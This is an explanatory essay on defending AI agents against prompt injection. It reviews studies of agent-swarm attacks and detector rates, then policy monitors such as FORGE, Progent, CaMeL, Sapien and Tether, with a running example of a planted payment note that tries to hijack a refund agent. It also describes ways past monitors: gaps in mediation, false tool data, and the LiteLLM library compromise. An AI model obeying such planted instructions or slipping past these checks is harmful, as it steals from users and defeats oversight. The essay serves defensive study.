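By autumn 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks carried over from the competition worked against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). The team then built a new attacker from 16 agents that shared notes, and gave it up to 320 attempts in each of 100 invented scenarios. The attacker always tried to trigger a tool call that was unrelated to the user's task and usually harmless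 in itself, so a model could not resist just by recognising something dangerous.

Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted attack in 66 scenarios. The other six each did so in 1 to 10. The attacker's ability made a large difference. Within 150 attempts, Argon resisted all or nearly all attacks by weaker models, but only 87 per cent of those by another copy of Argon. A model's record against current attackers may therefore overstate its resistance to the next generation of attackers.

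### What training and filters still achieve

Better-trained models resist more attacks. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model. These attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Argon's 66 scenarios are also a large improvement on Gemini 3.8 Flash's 10. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts has to spend more and risks being noticed.

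Kurakin and colleagues ran their main test with Google's safety classifiers and other outside defences switched off, and attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios. In a smaller test with those defences on, attacks on the same model succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The defences don't explain the whole difference, because the attacker in the smaller test used a weaker model, had about 25 attempts and pursued openly malicious goals. But many real attackers may be closer to that one than to a swarm of Argon agents.

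Filters also work well on common attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that one detector caught about 92 per cent of injections that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, and about 99 per cent of attempts to extract data. These attacks tend to contain stock phrases or addresses that a pattern can match. The detector caught only about 37 per cent of injections that read like legitimate requests. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, since a developer can add one without changing the model.

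Developers can combine a filter with the model's own resistance to attacks. If a filter stopped 90 per cent of attempts and the model resisted 99 per cent of the rest, 1 attempt in 1,000 would succeed, and an attacker would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The risk could be higher if the filter and the model don't fail independently, since text that reads like an ordinary request may get past both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend systems that also limit what the agent can do and prevent untrusted text from controlling its actions.

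## Why might a check on actions stop an attack nobody has seen?

An attacker can word a malicious payment note in countless ways, but every version that steals money from the refund agent's user has to lead to a send_money call with the wrong recipient or the wrong amount. Unlike a detector, which has to recognise the note, a policy check only has to recognise that the payment is wrong, so it may work even if nobody has seen the note before.

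### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The harm requires an action that has to pass the checkpoint.
2. Every action goes through the checkpoint, and the attacker cannot alter it.
3. The attacker cannot influence the policy.
4. The policy forbids the harmful action and still allows the user's task.

If all four conditions are true, the attack fails regardless of how it is worded or how well the model resists it.

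Sets make the reasoning exact. Take all the sequences of tool calls that an agent could propose. Let P be the sequences that the policy admits, G those that reach the attacker's goal, and T those that complete the user's task. Premise 4 then consists of two conditions:

- P ∩ G = ∅. No sequence of tool calls that the policy admits reaches the attacker's goal.
- P ∩ T ≠ ∅. The policy admits at least one way to complete the task.

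The second condition rules out a policy that simply refuses every call.

Let x be any text the attacker plants, and let e(x) be the sequence of calls that the harness executes after the model reads x. The checkpoint blocks every sequence outside P (premise 2), so e(x) is in P. P and G have no sequence in common, so e(x) is not in G. This holds for every x, including texts that nobody has written yet. A detector could offer the same guarantee only if it flagged every x that would lead to a sequence in G, and its developers would have to anticipate all of those texts.

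The argument also needs the other two premises. If the attacker could do the harm without a tool call, keeping e(x) out of G would not prevent it. If the attacker could influence the policy, P would change with x.

The same calls can have different effects in different situations, so G must include every sequence of calls that would reach the goal in some situation the attacker could bring about. The analytical defence rate is the share of attacker goals for which P ∩ G is empty.

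### The refund agent under a policy

Suppose the user received two payments in the past week: $40 from a friend and one cent from a stranger, whose note says that refunds must go to a different account. The user asks the agent to refund the friend. The policy allows the agent one payment per request, which must go to an account that paid the user in the past week and cannot exceed what that account sent.

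| Payment the hijacked agent proposes | Result |
|---|---|
| $40 to the account named in the note | Refused, because that account has not paid the user |
| $2,000 to the account the stranger paid from | Refused, because the stranger sent only one cent |
| One cent to the account the stranger paid from | Allowed, but the friend's refund has to wait for a new request |
| $40 to the friend | Allowed, and this is what the user wanted |

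At worst, the stranger gets one cent back and uses up the agent's only payment. The results would be the same if the stranger had written the note in an obscure encoding, sent it by email, or used a swarm of agents to find the most persuasive wording.

A check that can only block actions cannot stop an attacker whose goal is met when the agent does nothing. For example, a stranger who only wants to stop the refund can succeed by having the hijacked agent make no payment, because every policy allows an agent to make no calls.

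The example was chosen to satisfy the premises. Premise 1 holds because money can leave the account only through a payment call. It did not hold in EchoLeak, where the data leaked through Copilot's answer. Premise 3 holds because the rules use account numbers and amounts from the bank's records. If the rules had taken the refund account from the note, the stranger could have chosen the permitted recipient. For an open-ended task, such as managing an inbox, there may be no policy that satisfies premise 4.

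### Reference monitors and system-call filters

Computer security researchers reached much the same argument in the early 1970s. Testers could find and fix flaws in an operating system, but this never showed that no flaws were left. With the reference monitor in Anderson's study, engineers could concentrate on getting one small checkpoint right instead of having to remove every flaw from everything else.

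*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles for such mechanisms. "Complete mediation" requires the system to check every access to every object, which is half of premise 2. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design small and simple. "Fail-safe defaults" means the system allows only what is explicitly permitted, rather than everything that isn't explicitly excluded.

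Fail-safe defaults matter most for unseen attacks. To list forbidden accounts, a rule-writer has to know which ones are dangerous, and a thief can open a new one, whereas listing permitted accounts requires no knowledge of the thief. Both lists will have omissions. If the permitted list omits a legitimate account, the agent refuses a payment and the user complains, but if the forbidden list omits a thief's account, the payment goes through and perhaps nobody notices.

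Agent software doesn't always follow this principle. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that checks an agent's tool calls and allows them, refuses them or asks the user. It refuses malformed calls and calls to unknown tools. But in the published procedure, if no rule matches a call to a known tool, the runtime allows the call unless someone has marked that tool as needing confirmation. A developer could add a final rule that refuses everything else. Without one, the runtime allows some actions because nobody anticipated them.

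Operating systems apply the same idea to ordinary programs. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something such as open a file or start a network connection. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, gives system calls as an example of the requests that a reference monitor authorises. A system-call filter restricts a program to the calls it needs.

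For example, an image viewer may have a flaw, unknown to its developers, that lets a malicious picture run code inside it. If the filter forbids network connections, that code cannot send the user's files to anyone. The compromised viewer is like a hijacked agent because the attacker controls its requests but not which of them the kernel allows.

The attacker can still make any permitted call, though, and the kernel code that handles it may have its own flaw. We would have to measure how many software zero-days these filters stop in practice, because we can't work it out from their design. It is also easy to claim that a system has a reference monitor without showing that the monitor has the required properties. Microsoft designed the Windows NT line to include one, but it is unclear whether anyone has independently verified that it is tamperproof and always invoked.

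### Ways around the checkpoint

Palumbo and colleagues state what premise 2 requires in practice. Their monitor, FORGE, guarantees that a forbidden action never executes, provided two conditions hold:

- Complete mediation: the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it affects anything outside.
- Faithful observation: the facts that the monitor gives to the policy match what happened.

Both depend on where developers attach the monitor. It has to cover every route by which an action can leave the system and every point where something relevant to the policy happens. FORGE also records which events may have influenced which others. An extra link in this record may lead FORGE to block something harmless, while a missing link prevents the policy from taking that influence into account.

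All the software that performs these jobs belongs to the trusted computing base, and a flaw there can defeat a good policy. The developers might forget to connect the monitor to one of the ways the harness can start a tool. The monitor and the tool might interpret the same request differently, so that the monitor reads an approved recipient and the tool pays someone else. A file might change after the monitor approves it and before the harness runs it. These are ordinary software faults, and any of them could be a zero-day. The plugin flaw that AIR found in four coding agents was another fault of this kind.

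More detailed rules tend to make this problem worse. A monitor that only compares tool names with a list needs very little code, but one that tracks where information came from needs software to record, store and search that history. FORGE also lets policy authors call outside functions, including classifiers. A rule that relies on a classifier has the same weakness as a detector, because an attacker may find wording that changes the classifier's output.

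A tool that returns false data causes a different kind of failure. Suppose another company supplies the refund agent's list_transactions tool, and the tool falsely reports that the friend's $40 came from a thief's account. The policy will then allow a $40 payment to the thief. The monitor intercepts every call and applies every rule correctly, but it relies on false data, which in FORGE's terms is a failure of faithful observation.

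A tool may also do something its description leaves out, such as sending a copy of its input to its developer. Agentao has a read-only mode that blocks any tool not marked as read-only. This protects the user only if the mark is accurate, and a tool's supplier may have reasons to mislabel it. Jin, Jiao and Tong do not treat plugin metadata or outside tool descriptions as trustworthy, so someone has to check such marks before the runtime relies on them. They also acknowledge that the runtime cannot guarantee what an outside service does with an authorised request.

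### The LiteLLM compromise

Hostile code can also reach the agent's computer inside a software library and act without proposing a tool call. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many vendors through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. According to Datadog Security Labs, these were compromised releases of the real project, so checking the package's name would not have helped.

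According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that they ran in their automated build process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the attack to Trivy, which exposed a token for publishing packages. The attacker then uploaded the malicious versions straight to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code contained no malicious code, so a developer reviewing it would not have found the attack.

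The malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that programs use to log in to other systems, and sent what it found to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. PyPI reports that the malware ran on installation, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a security advisory, reports that it ran when a program loaded any part of the package. Either way, no model had to read a malicious instruction or propose a tool call.

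Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports an analyst's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI later reported more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best, since it runs the index and quarantined the packages. The download count does not show how many computers the malware reached, because an automated system can download the same package many times.

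Many victims probably did not choose to install the new version, or even LiteLLM itself. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the latest release. The analyst whose count Willison reports also found that 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. LiteLLM's maintainers warn that agent frameworks and MCP servers, which are programs that supply tools to agents, may have installed it as one of their components.

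If the refund agent's harness had loaded one of these versions, the malware could have copied the agent's bank credentials and sent them to the attacker, even with a correct policy on send_money. The attacker could then have made payments from another computer, where the checkpoint doesn't exist. Hostile code running in the same program as the monitor could also change the rules or switch the monitor off, though the LiteLLM malware reportedly stole credentials and did not target policy monitors.

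The attack was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that a bug in the malware made it start endless copies of a process until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the attack could have gone unnoticed for longer.

Ordinary software precautions would have helped more here than a policy on tool calls. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of each package, so an installer rejects anything else. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, which fixed its package versions in advance, were not affected. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have lasted much longer than this attack. But a cooldown can delay urgent security fixes, and it only works if somebody else finds the malware during the wait.

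### Moving the checkpoint out of the agent's reach

If the harness might contain hostile code, the monitor should at least run in a separate process, which is a running program with its own memory. The operating system normally stops other programs from changing that memory, so a poisoned library in the harness can't simply rewrite the monitor's rules.

Palumbo and colleagues keep FORGE's policy decisions outside the agent, which protects the monitor from tampering, but actions can still bypass it. They intercept actions by adding code at particular points in the agent's framework, such as where it starts a tool. If a library opens its own network connection, that connection does not pass through this point. FORGE's guarantee would cover it only if the developers had also added code to intercept connections made that way.

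In a stronger design, the agent can reach the network only through the monitor, which also holds the credentials. The operating system can block all other network traffic from the harness. FORGE's monitor can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so the refund agent could propose a payment without ever having the bank's token. Malware that searched the harness would not find the token, and the network block would stop the malware from sending out anything else it found.

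The monitor then becomes the most valuable target, since it holds the credentials and has its own libraries. If its developers had installed the malicious LiteLLM there, the attacker could have stolen the token from the monitor instead. The monitor and the agent also rely on the same operating system, and Agentao excludes from its scope attacks that fully compromise the host or its kernel.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, try to reduce this dependence with hardware. Their system, Omega, runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects even from the cloud company that owns the computer. The design divides the software into three privilege levels:

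1. A small trusted monitor has the most privileges. It checks the software that starts after it and controls which memory the lower levels can use.
2. The platform and the orchestrator sit in the middle. The orchestrator launches the agents and checks their calls against the policy.
3. The agents and the language model have the fewest privileges. An agent has no direct network access and has to ask the platform to contact a tool or another agent.

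In this design, a poisoned library inside an agent could still read the agent's data, but it could not open its own connection to the attacker. Every outgoing message would have to pass the policy check. The hardware would also prevent the library from changing the policy engine's memory.

Omega also produces an attestation, a signed report identifying the software that ran. It fingerprints each component, and users compare the fingerprints with those of the versions they expect. This can reveal an unauthorised substitution, but not malicious code that was already in the approved version. If a developer had approved an agent containing the poisoned LiteLLM, the fingerprints would have matched. Bodea and colleagues assume that an approved component behaves as expected and do not try to defend against its later compromise.

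The trusted part of Omega is also fairly large. The prototype's platform uses Linux, and its orchestrator is written in Python. A flaw or a poisoned package in the orchestrator would be on the trusted side of the hardware barrier. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to verify the attestation protocol, but the proof does not cover flaws in the policy engine or the rest of the code. They also exclude physical attacks, denial of service and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

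They tested five types of attack with GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model. Each test combined a user's request with a malicious instruction and simulated tools. The results were as follows:

| Attack | Success without policy | Success with policy | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking private data | 99.5% | 0% | Limited accessible resources or blocked the way out |
| Repeating an action, such as a purchase | 90% | 0% | Limited the number of calls |
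| Opening forbidden files | 100% | 0% | Allowed only listed files |
| Using privileged tools | 99.5% | 0% | Refused tools that no rule permitted |
| Disrupting a task, for example by raising the amount of a transfer | 100% | 0%, with user confirmation | Asked the user to approve the action |

These results show that the policy engine can block known kinds of attack, but they are weak evidence about zero-days because Bodea and colleagues knew the attacks and wrote a suitable policy for each type. Some of the rules are general enough to stop other attacks, but the test did not measure that. The last result also depends on the user noticing something is wrong and refusing.

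Bodea and colleagues tested the prototype without the separation into hardware privilege levels, which it did not yet include, and without trusted boot, which checks each component as the system starts. They estimated from a separate measurement that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03 per cent to the time a task takes, but the tests did not include attacks on the separation.

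Blocking the attacks did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99 per cent of requests in normal conditions and 71 per cent with a malicious instruction in its context. The policy raised the latter figure to 81 per cent, because the model sometimes corrected itself after a call was blocked. In the remaining cases, the attack still prevented the agent from completing the user's task.

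### Proving that a check ran

Someone who uses another company's agent has a further problem. The company may advertise a policy check that it has misconfigured, or never switched on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way for the user to find out. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. The system works in four steps:

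1. The company puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads it into a hardware-protected environment, which records the wrapper's fingerprint.
2. The company then loads its private agent. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
3. When the agent answers a user, the environment signs a document containing the wrapper's fingerprint and a second fingerprint of the request and answer.
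4. The user calculates both fingerprints independently and checks the signature.

The user can confirm that the named guardrail ran for a given answer without seeing the company's private prompts. In simulated attacks, verification caught every change to the guardrail's code, the signed document and the answer. The protected environment slowed the guardrails and the agent's responses by 25 to 38 per cent, and the computer it required cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic alternative. The user still has to trust the cloud company, in this case Amazon Web Services, to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys.

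The same method could show that a policy monitor ran, provided the wrapper handled every tool call. But the proof applies to only one answer, so it does not rule out a second copy of the agent acting for the company without a guardrail.

A guardrail can run and still miss unsafe content. Jin, Duan and colleagues tested two guardrails, one of which, Llama Guard 3, identified only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in their data. Because the guardrail is open source, a dishonest company can also study it and design an agent to get past it. The researchers therefore warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

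The wrapper might also contain an unknown flaw. The fingerprint does not cover the company's agent, so an agent that could run commands inside the protected environment might bypass the guardrail while the proof remained valid. Jin, Duan and colleagues suggest letting companies add only prompts and similar text, not executable code. This would remove one way around the guardrail, but a company whose agent needs its own code would have to publish that code as part of the wrapper or do without the proof.

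## What kinds of rules can be enforced while an agent runs?

The refund policy described earlier limits the agent to one payment and ties its recipient and amount to what the user has received. A send_money call contains only a recipient and an amount, so to enforce this policy the checkpoint also needs the bank's records and a log of earlier payments. Policy systems differ mainly in how much of this information they collect, and this determines which rules they can enforce.

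In the examples below, the friend who sent $40 is called Anna, and the account named in the stranger's note belongs to a thief.

### Rules about a single call

A per-call rule evaluates one proposed tool call at a time, usually based on the tool's name and arguments. An allow-list of tools is one example, and limits on arguments make it more precise. For refunds, a rule could cap each payment at $100 or permit payments only to the user's saved payees.

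Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement action. Their own example asks the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. A version for refunds could be:

```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger send_money
check
    !is_saved_payee
enforce
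    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a payment, AgentSpec runs is_saved_payee, a short function that the developer supplies. If the recipient is not a saved payee, the agent pauses and the user decides. AgentSpec can also stop the task, run a predefined action instead, or ask the model to reconsider, though asking offers little protection if an attacker already controls the model.

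A rule takes effect only when all its conditions hold, and when no rule takes effect, the action proceeds. If a developer put "not a saved payee" and "over $100" in the same rule, a $50 payment to the thief would go through, so the two conditions need separate rules.

A developer can offset that default by writing an allow-list into a rule's condition. Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. Their rule for pouring liquids stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant. The rule therefore protects a laptop even though nobody listed laptops as a danger.

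Rules written for specific dangers have narrower coverage. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a paper on trust in agents that carry out long tasks, used AgentSpec as a baseline with three rules against destructive file deletion, sending data out by web request, and access to system files. The failures it studied included agents drifting from their role or rewriting their goal, which none of those rules covers.

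Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, start from refusal instead. A Progent policy lists the calls that the agent may make, with conditions on their arguments, and blocks any call that matches no rule. It can also contain rules that forbid particular calls. For Anna's refund, the ideal policy would be:

```
allow list_transactions()
allow send_money(recipient = Anna's account, amount = 40)
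```

Nobody can write the second line in advance, because the agent learns Anna's account number only when list_transactions returns. Progent therefore changes the policy during the run. A language model reads each tool result and may propose a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, then compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, the change is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. A change that allows more calls is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a setting chosen in advance. A change that removes one permission and adds another has to be approved too, or an attacker could trade a harmless permission for a harmful one.

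Suppose the policy at first allows only list_transactions. After the agent reads the payments, the model proposes also allowing a $40 payment to Anna. This expands the policy, so the user sees the proposal and approves it. If the stranger's note fools the model into proposing a payment to the thief's account, the user can refuse. A deployment that approves all expansions automatically would lose this protection.

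Now suppose the first policy allowed payments to any account, so that the user wouldn't have to approve one. The note then tricks the model into allowing payments only to the thief's account. Because this narrows the policy, Progent applies it without the user's approval, and the agent can pay the thief. Progent's guarantee still holds, because the agent gained no new permissions. The mistake was making the first policy too broad.

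Without such updates, a rule about one call cannot compare a payment with the bank's records or count earlier payments, so a $100 cap allows fifty payments of $100. Researchers disagree about whether AgentSpec belongs in this category. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as stateless, while Tiffany and colleagues include it among systems that can express dependencies between calls. AgentSpec's formal definition supports Tiffany and colleagues, since it gives a condition access to the user's request and the run so far. A developer could therefore program the whole refund policy into one condition, but would have to write the code that searches the history.

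### Rules about where data came from

The same call can be harmless or harmful depending on the data that influenced it. Palumbo and colleagues point out that an outgoing email may be safe if its text depends only on a public document, and unsafe if it depends on both a confidential file and a document that an outsider wrote. Information-flow control labels data by secrecy or origin, passes the labels on to whatever the data influences, and restricts where labelled data may go.

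CaMeL, a 2025 design by a team that overlaps with AgentDojo's, combines this with a separation between planning and reading. One model receives the user's request but no retrieved data, and writes a plan as a short program. A second model has no access to tools and extracts information from untrusted text when the program needs it. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks each tool call against a policy. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for using the design in companies, the plans use a restricted form of Python. A plan for Anna's refund might be:

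```
payments = list_transactions()
annas    = find(payments, sender = "Anna")
send_money(recipient = annas.account, amount = annas.amount)
```

The planning model writes all three lines before any part of the system opens the stranger's note, so the note cannot add a step or change which field supplies the recipient. Even if the note misleads the second model, that model cannot make a payment.

The labels matter when a task requires information from free text. Suppose Anna has changed banks and written her new account number in her payment note, and the user asks the agent to use it. The program must get the number from the second model, and the interpreter labels it as text from the note. A policy could require that a payment's recipient come from the user or from the bank's own account field. The interpreter would then refuse a payment to Anna's new account or to the thief's unless the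 user confirmed it.

Untrusted data can still affect a plan's result without changing its steps. If the bank lets customers choose their display names, the stranger could use "Anna", and the program might select the wrong payment. The damage would be small. The program takes the account and the amount from the same record, so the stranger would get one cent back. A plan that took the amount from elsewhere would be less safe.

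A fixed plan also doesn't suit every task. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the planning model cannot write the steps without reading the list. Tiffany and colleagues describe CaMeL as limited to single-turn tasks that the plan can carry out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because the language's exceptions and ability to inspect its own code make a plan hard to analyse before it runs. It recommends a language designed for security instead.

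### FORGE's record of influences

FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, requires no plan. The agent chooses its own actions, and FORGE records what may have influenced them. It represents every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph and links each one to the later events that may depend on it. A model's output depends on everything in its prompt, so FORGE links the output to every message there, without identifying which sentence mattered.

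A graph is more useful than a simple log when several agents work at once. If one agent reads a hostile web page while another drafts an email, the log would list the page before the email even if the second agent received nothing from the first. In that case, the graph would have no link between the page and the email.

FORGE's policies use Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. Palumbo and colleagues' main example has a rule for spreading a label and another for using it:

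```
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event. FORGE denies an action that sends something outside, is tainted, and carries secret information. Other rules initially label untrusted documents as Tainted and secret files as HasSecret, and spread HasSecret in the same way as Tainted.

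In one example, an agent reads an outside vendor's document that contains planted instructions, then reads a confidential file and tries to email an external address. FORGE traces the email back to both the vendor's document and the confidential file, and blocks the email. The first rule refers to itself, so the label also reaches an email many steps removed from the document.

The refund agent's list of payments contains notes by outsiders, so everything the agent does after reading it is tainted. A rule against payments by a tainted agent would stop both the theft and Anna's refund. Palumbo and colleagues compared a rule set of this type, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, with one that looks at individual arguments. The second set checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the destination came from an acceptable source, so it can permit an action even after the agent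 has read untrusted text.

A refund policy of this second type could look like this, where PaymentReceived covers only the past week and DependsOn includes indirect links:

```
Matches(a) :- SendMoney(a, account, amount), DependsOn(a, r),
              PaymentReceived(r, account, sent), amount <= sent.
Deny(a)    :- SendMoney(a, _, _), not Matches(a).
Deny(a)    :- SendMoney(a, _, _), DependsOn(a, b), PaymentMade(b).
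```

A payment matches if the agent has seen a record in which the same account sent at least that amount. FORGE denies any payment that doesn't match or that depends on an earlier payment. This stops the diverted refund and keeps a hijacked agent from emptying the account through a long series of genuine-looking refunds. As written, the rule against dependent payments would miss a payment that a second agent made in parallel, because neither payment depends on the other. To catch it, the policy's author would need another rule that counts all payments in the session.

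Before each action, FORGE gathers facts about the proposed call, who is responsible for it, and the events leading up to it. It waits until the graph includes all those events, because otherwise an agent could read a hostile document and act before the label had spread. The Datalog engine then derives every fact that follows from the rules. With a finite set of facts, this process always ends in a definite answer.

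The same method can enforce procedures. In one case study, a coding agent may publish its changes only after security scans have covered every recent edit, including any made after an earlier scan. In another, a group of agents must get a supervisor's approval in each session before looking up drug labels.

### Rules about sequences of calls

FORGE tracks where data came from and can also take account of earlier actions, so it is stateful. Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues, bases its policy on the order of actions. It describes the sequences of calls that would complete the user's task and refuses everything else, so it can refuse a call that comes too early or too late, even if no rule names that call as dangerous.

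The descriptions are based on regular expressions, which programmers normally use to define patterns of characters. Here each element is a tool call:

- `a . b` means a and then b.
- `a + b` means either a or b.
- `a*` means a any number of times, including none.
- `a || b` means both, with their steps in any interleaving.

The last of these is useful when a user asks for two independent tasks. The agent may switch between them, but each task's steps stay in order.

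A policy can also store a completed call under a name and use its result to check later calls. Sapien's policy generator, a language model that sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, writes a new policy for each task. For Anna's refund, it might write:

```
list_transactions@tx .
send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(is_annas_account),
           amount    = PREDICATE(is_annas_amount))
```

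"@tx" stores the call and its result as tx. The two predicates are short Python functions that return true or false. is_annas_account looks for a payment from Anna in tx and compares its account number with the proposed recipient, and is_annas_amount compares the amounts in the same way.

Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton, a set of numbered states with permitted moves between them. Here the agent starts in state 0, reaches state 1 after reading the payments, and reaches state 2 after making the refund. The following run includes several attempts by a hijacked agent:

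| Proposed call | Decision | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| send_money to Anna, $40 | Refused, because state 0 permits only list_transactions | 0 |
| list_transactions | Allowed, and Sapien stores the result as tx | 1 |
| send_money to the thief, $40 | Refused, because tx contains no payment from Anna with this account | 1 |
| send_money to Anna, $2,000 | Refused, because Anna's payment in tx was $40 | 1 |
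| send_money to Anna, $40 | Allowed | 2 |
| send_money to Anna, $40 | Refused, because state 2 permits no further calls | 2 |

From the second row onwards, tx contains the stranger's note, but the predicates check only the sender, account and amount. Each refusal names the argument that failed and includes the predicate's code, so an agent that made an honest mistake can correct it.

In Sapien's language, each predicate receives a single argument, so it cannot compare the proposed recipient with the proposed amount. If the policy generator had required only that the account and the amount each appear somewhere in the list, a hijacked agent could have sent $40 to the stranger, because the stranger's account and Anna's $40 are both there. Selecting Anna's payment by name prevents this, provided no one else on the list is called Anna.

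Sometimes a call could fit more than one place in the policy. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a request to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob. Each part begins with an email search, so the agent's first search could belong to either. Sapien keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored results. When the agent later forwards an email, Sapien discards the possibility in which the stored search did not return Acme's invoice. It refuses a call only if none of the remaining possibilities permits it.

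A Sapien policy can permit many routes to the same result, and the agent chooses among them as it runs. This gives the agent more freedom than a CaMeL plan, which is a single program.

### Deferred parts and semantic predicates

Sapien can also defer part of a policy until the agent has more information. For the request "Do the tasks on my TODO list", the initial policy permits the agent to fetch the list and defers the rest. Once the agent has the list, Sapien passes its contents to the policy generator, which writes rules for those tasks. If the list contains "refund Anna", the new rules would cover that refund. Without deferral, the policy would have to permit any call after the fetch, since any tool might be necessary.

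The drawback is that the policy generator now reads outside text. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's wishes, because asking an agent to follow a list is like copying the list into the request. This argument works well for a private list but is weaker for a shared page that colleagues can edit, because a user who delegates errands to that page has probably not agreed to every payment a colleague might add. The attacker still has to control the source that the user named, so instructions in a payment note would not reach the policy generator unless the user had asked the agent to follow that note.

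Some conditions depend on meaning and have no exact test. If the agent also writes to Anna about her refund, code can check the address but not whether the message is accurate. Sapien handles such conditions with semantic predicates, which ask a language model a narrow yes-or-no question. The model receives only the texts it needs, such as the payment record and the draft message. An attacker may still fool the model, but the other conditions still apply, so the worst result is a misleading message to Anna, since the agent can't send it to anyone else.

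Sapien does not label data by secrecy, so each policy must cover the places where confidential information might go. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that CaMeL's disclosure rules could complement Sapien's, and that Sapien could adopt conditions on what influenced an action, like those in FORGE.

### Rules about what a command does

All the rules for send_money work because its arguments describe its effect. Many agents, especially coding agents, also have a tool that runs any shell command or program. The argument of run_python(source), for example, is code, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien's predicates cannot check whether arbitrary code matches the user's intent.

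A monitor can search the code for dangerous commands, as some AgentSpec rules do. But a script can assemble a command from pieces while it runs, or call a second script that the monitor never examined. Even a short command such as "run the tests" may start hundreds of programs. Checking a command's effects after it runs would reveal what it does, but by then it might have deleted the user's files or sent them to an attacker.

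Tether gets around this by running the command on a disposable copy. Sistla and colleagues describe a process with five main steps:

1. Tether starts the command in a sandbox with a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. A tracing tool records the command's system calls. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests before they leave the computer.
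3. Software called Isolate works out which programs ran, which files they read and where their output went. It translates this into a few general actions, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
4. The monitor checks those actions against the policy.
5. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

The proxy has to decide on each network request while the command is still running, since a program may need the reply to continue. Tether checks everything the command has done up to that point, then forwards or drops the request. If it blocks something later in the same command, it can discard the file changes but cannot recall a request that has already gone out, so a blocked script may have completed part of its work.

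Tether keeps a label for every file and another for the agent's context, which is everything the model has read. In the simplest version the labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Write σ(f) for the label of file f, T for the label of the context, and x ⊔ y for the stricter of two labels. The main rules are:

- Reading file f changes T to T ⊔ σ(f), because the model has now seen the contents.
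- Writing to file f changes σ(f) to σ(f) ⊔ T, because the text may draw on anything the model has seen.
- Copying file s to file d changes σ(d) to σ(s) ⊔ loc(d), where loc(d) is the label of the destination folder. T stays the same, because the contents never reach the model.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with three commands. An agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The first and third commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command would have to allow both or refuse both. Tether allows the first upload and the copy, but the copy changes the report's label to Sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. Passing the inventory through several temporary files doesn't get around the block, because each copy keeps the label.

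For the refund agent, a rule in Tether's style could protect the user's bank statements:

```
rule keep_statements_private : on uploadNet(src, dest)
  if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public ∨ dest ∈ BankHosts
  then allow else deny
```

This rule permits an upload if the file is public or going to the bank. A second rule, on data sent from the model's context, would be needed for cases where the agent reads a bank statement and types its contents into a web request.

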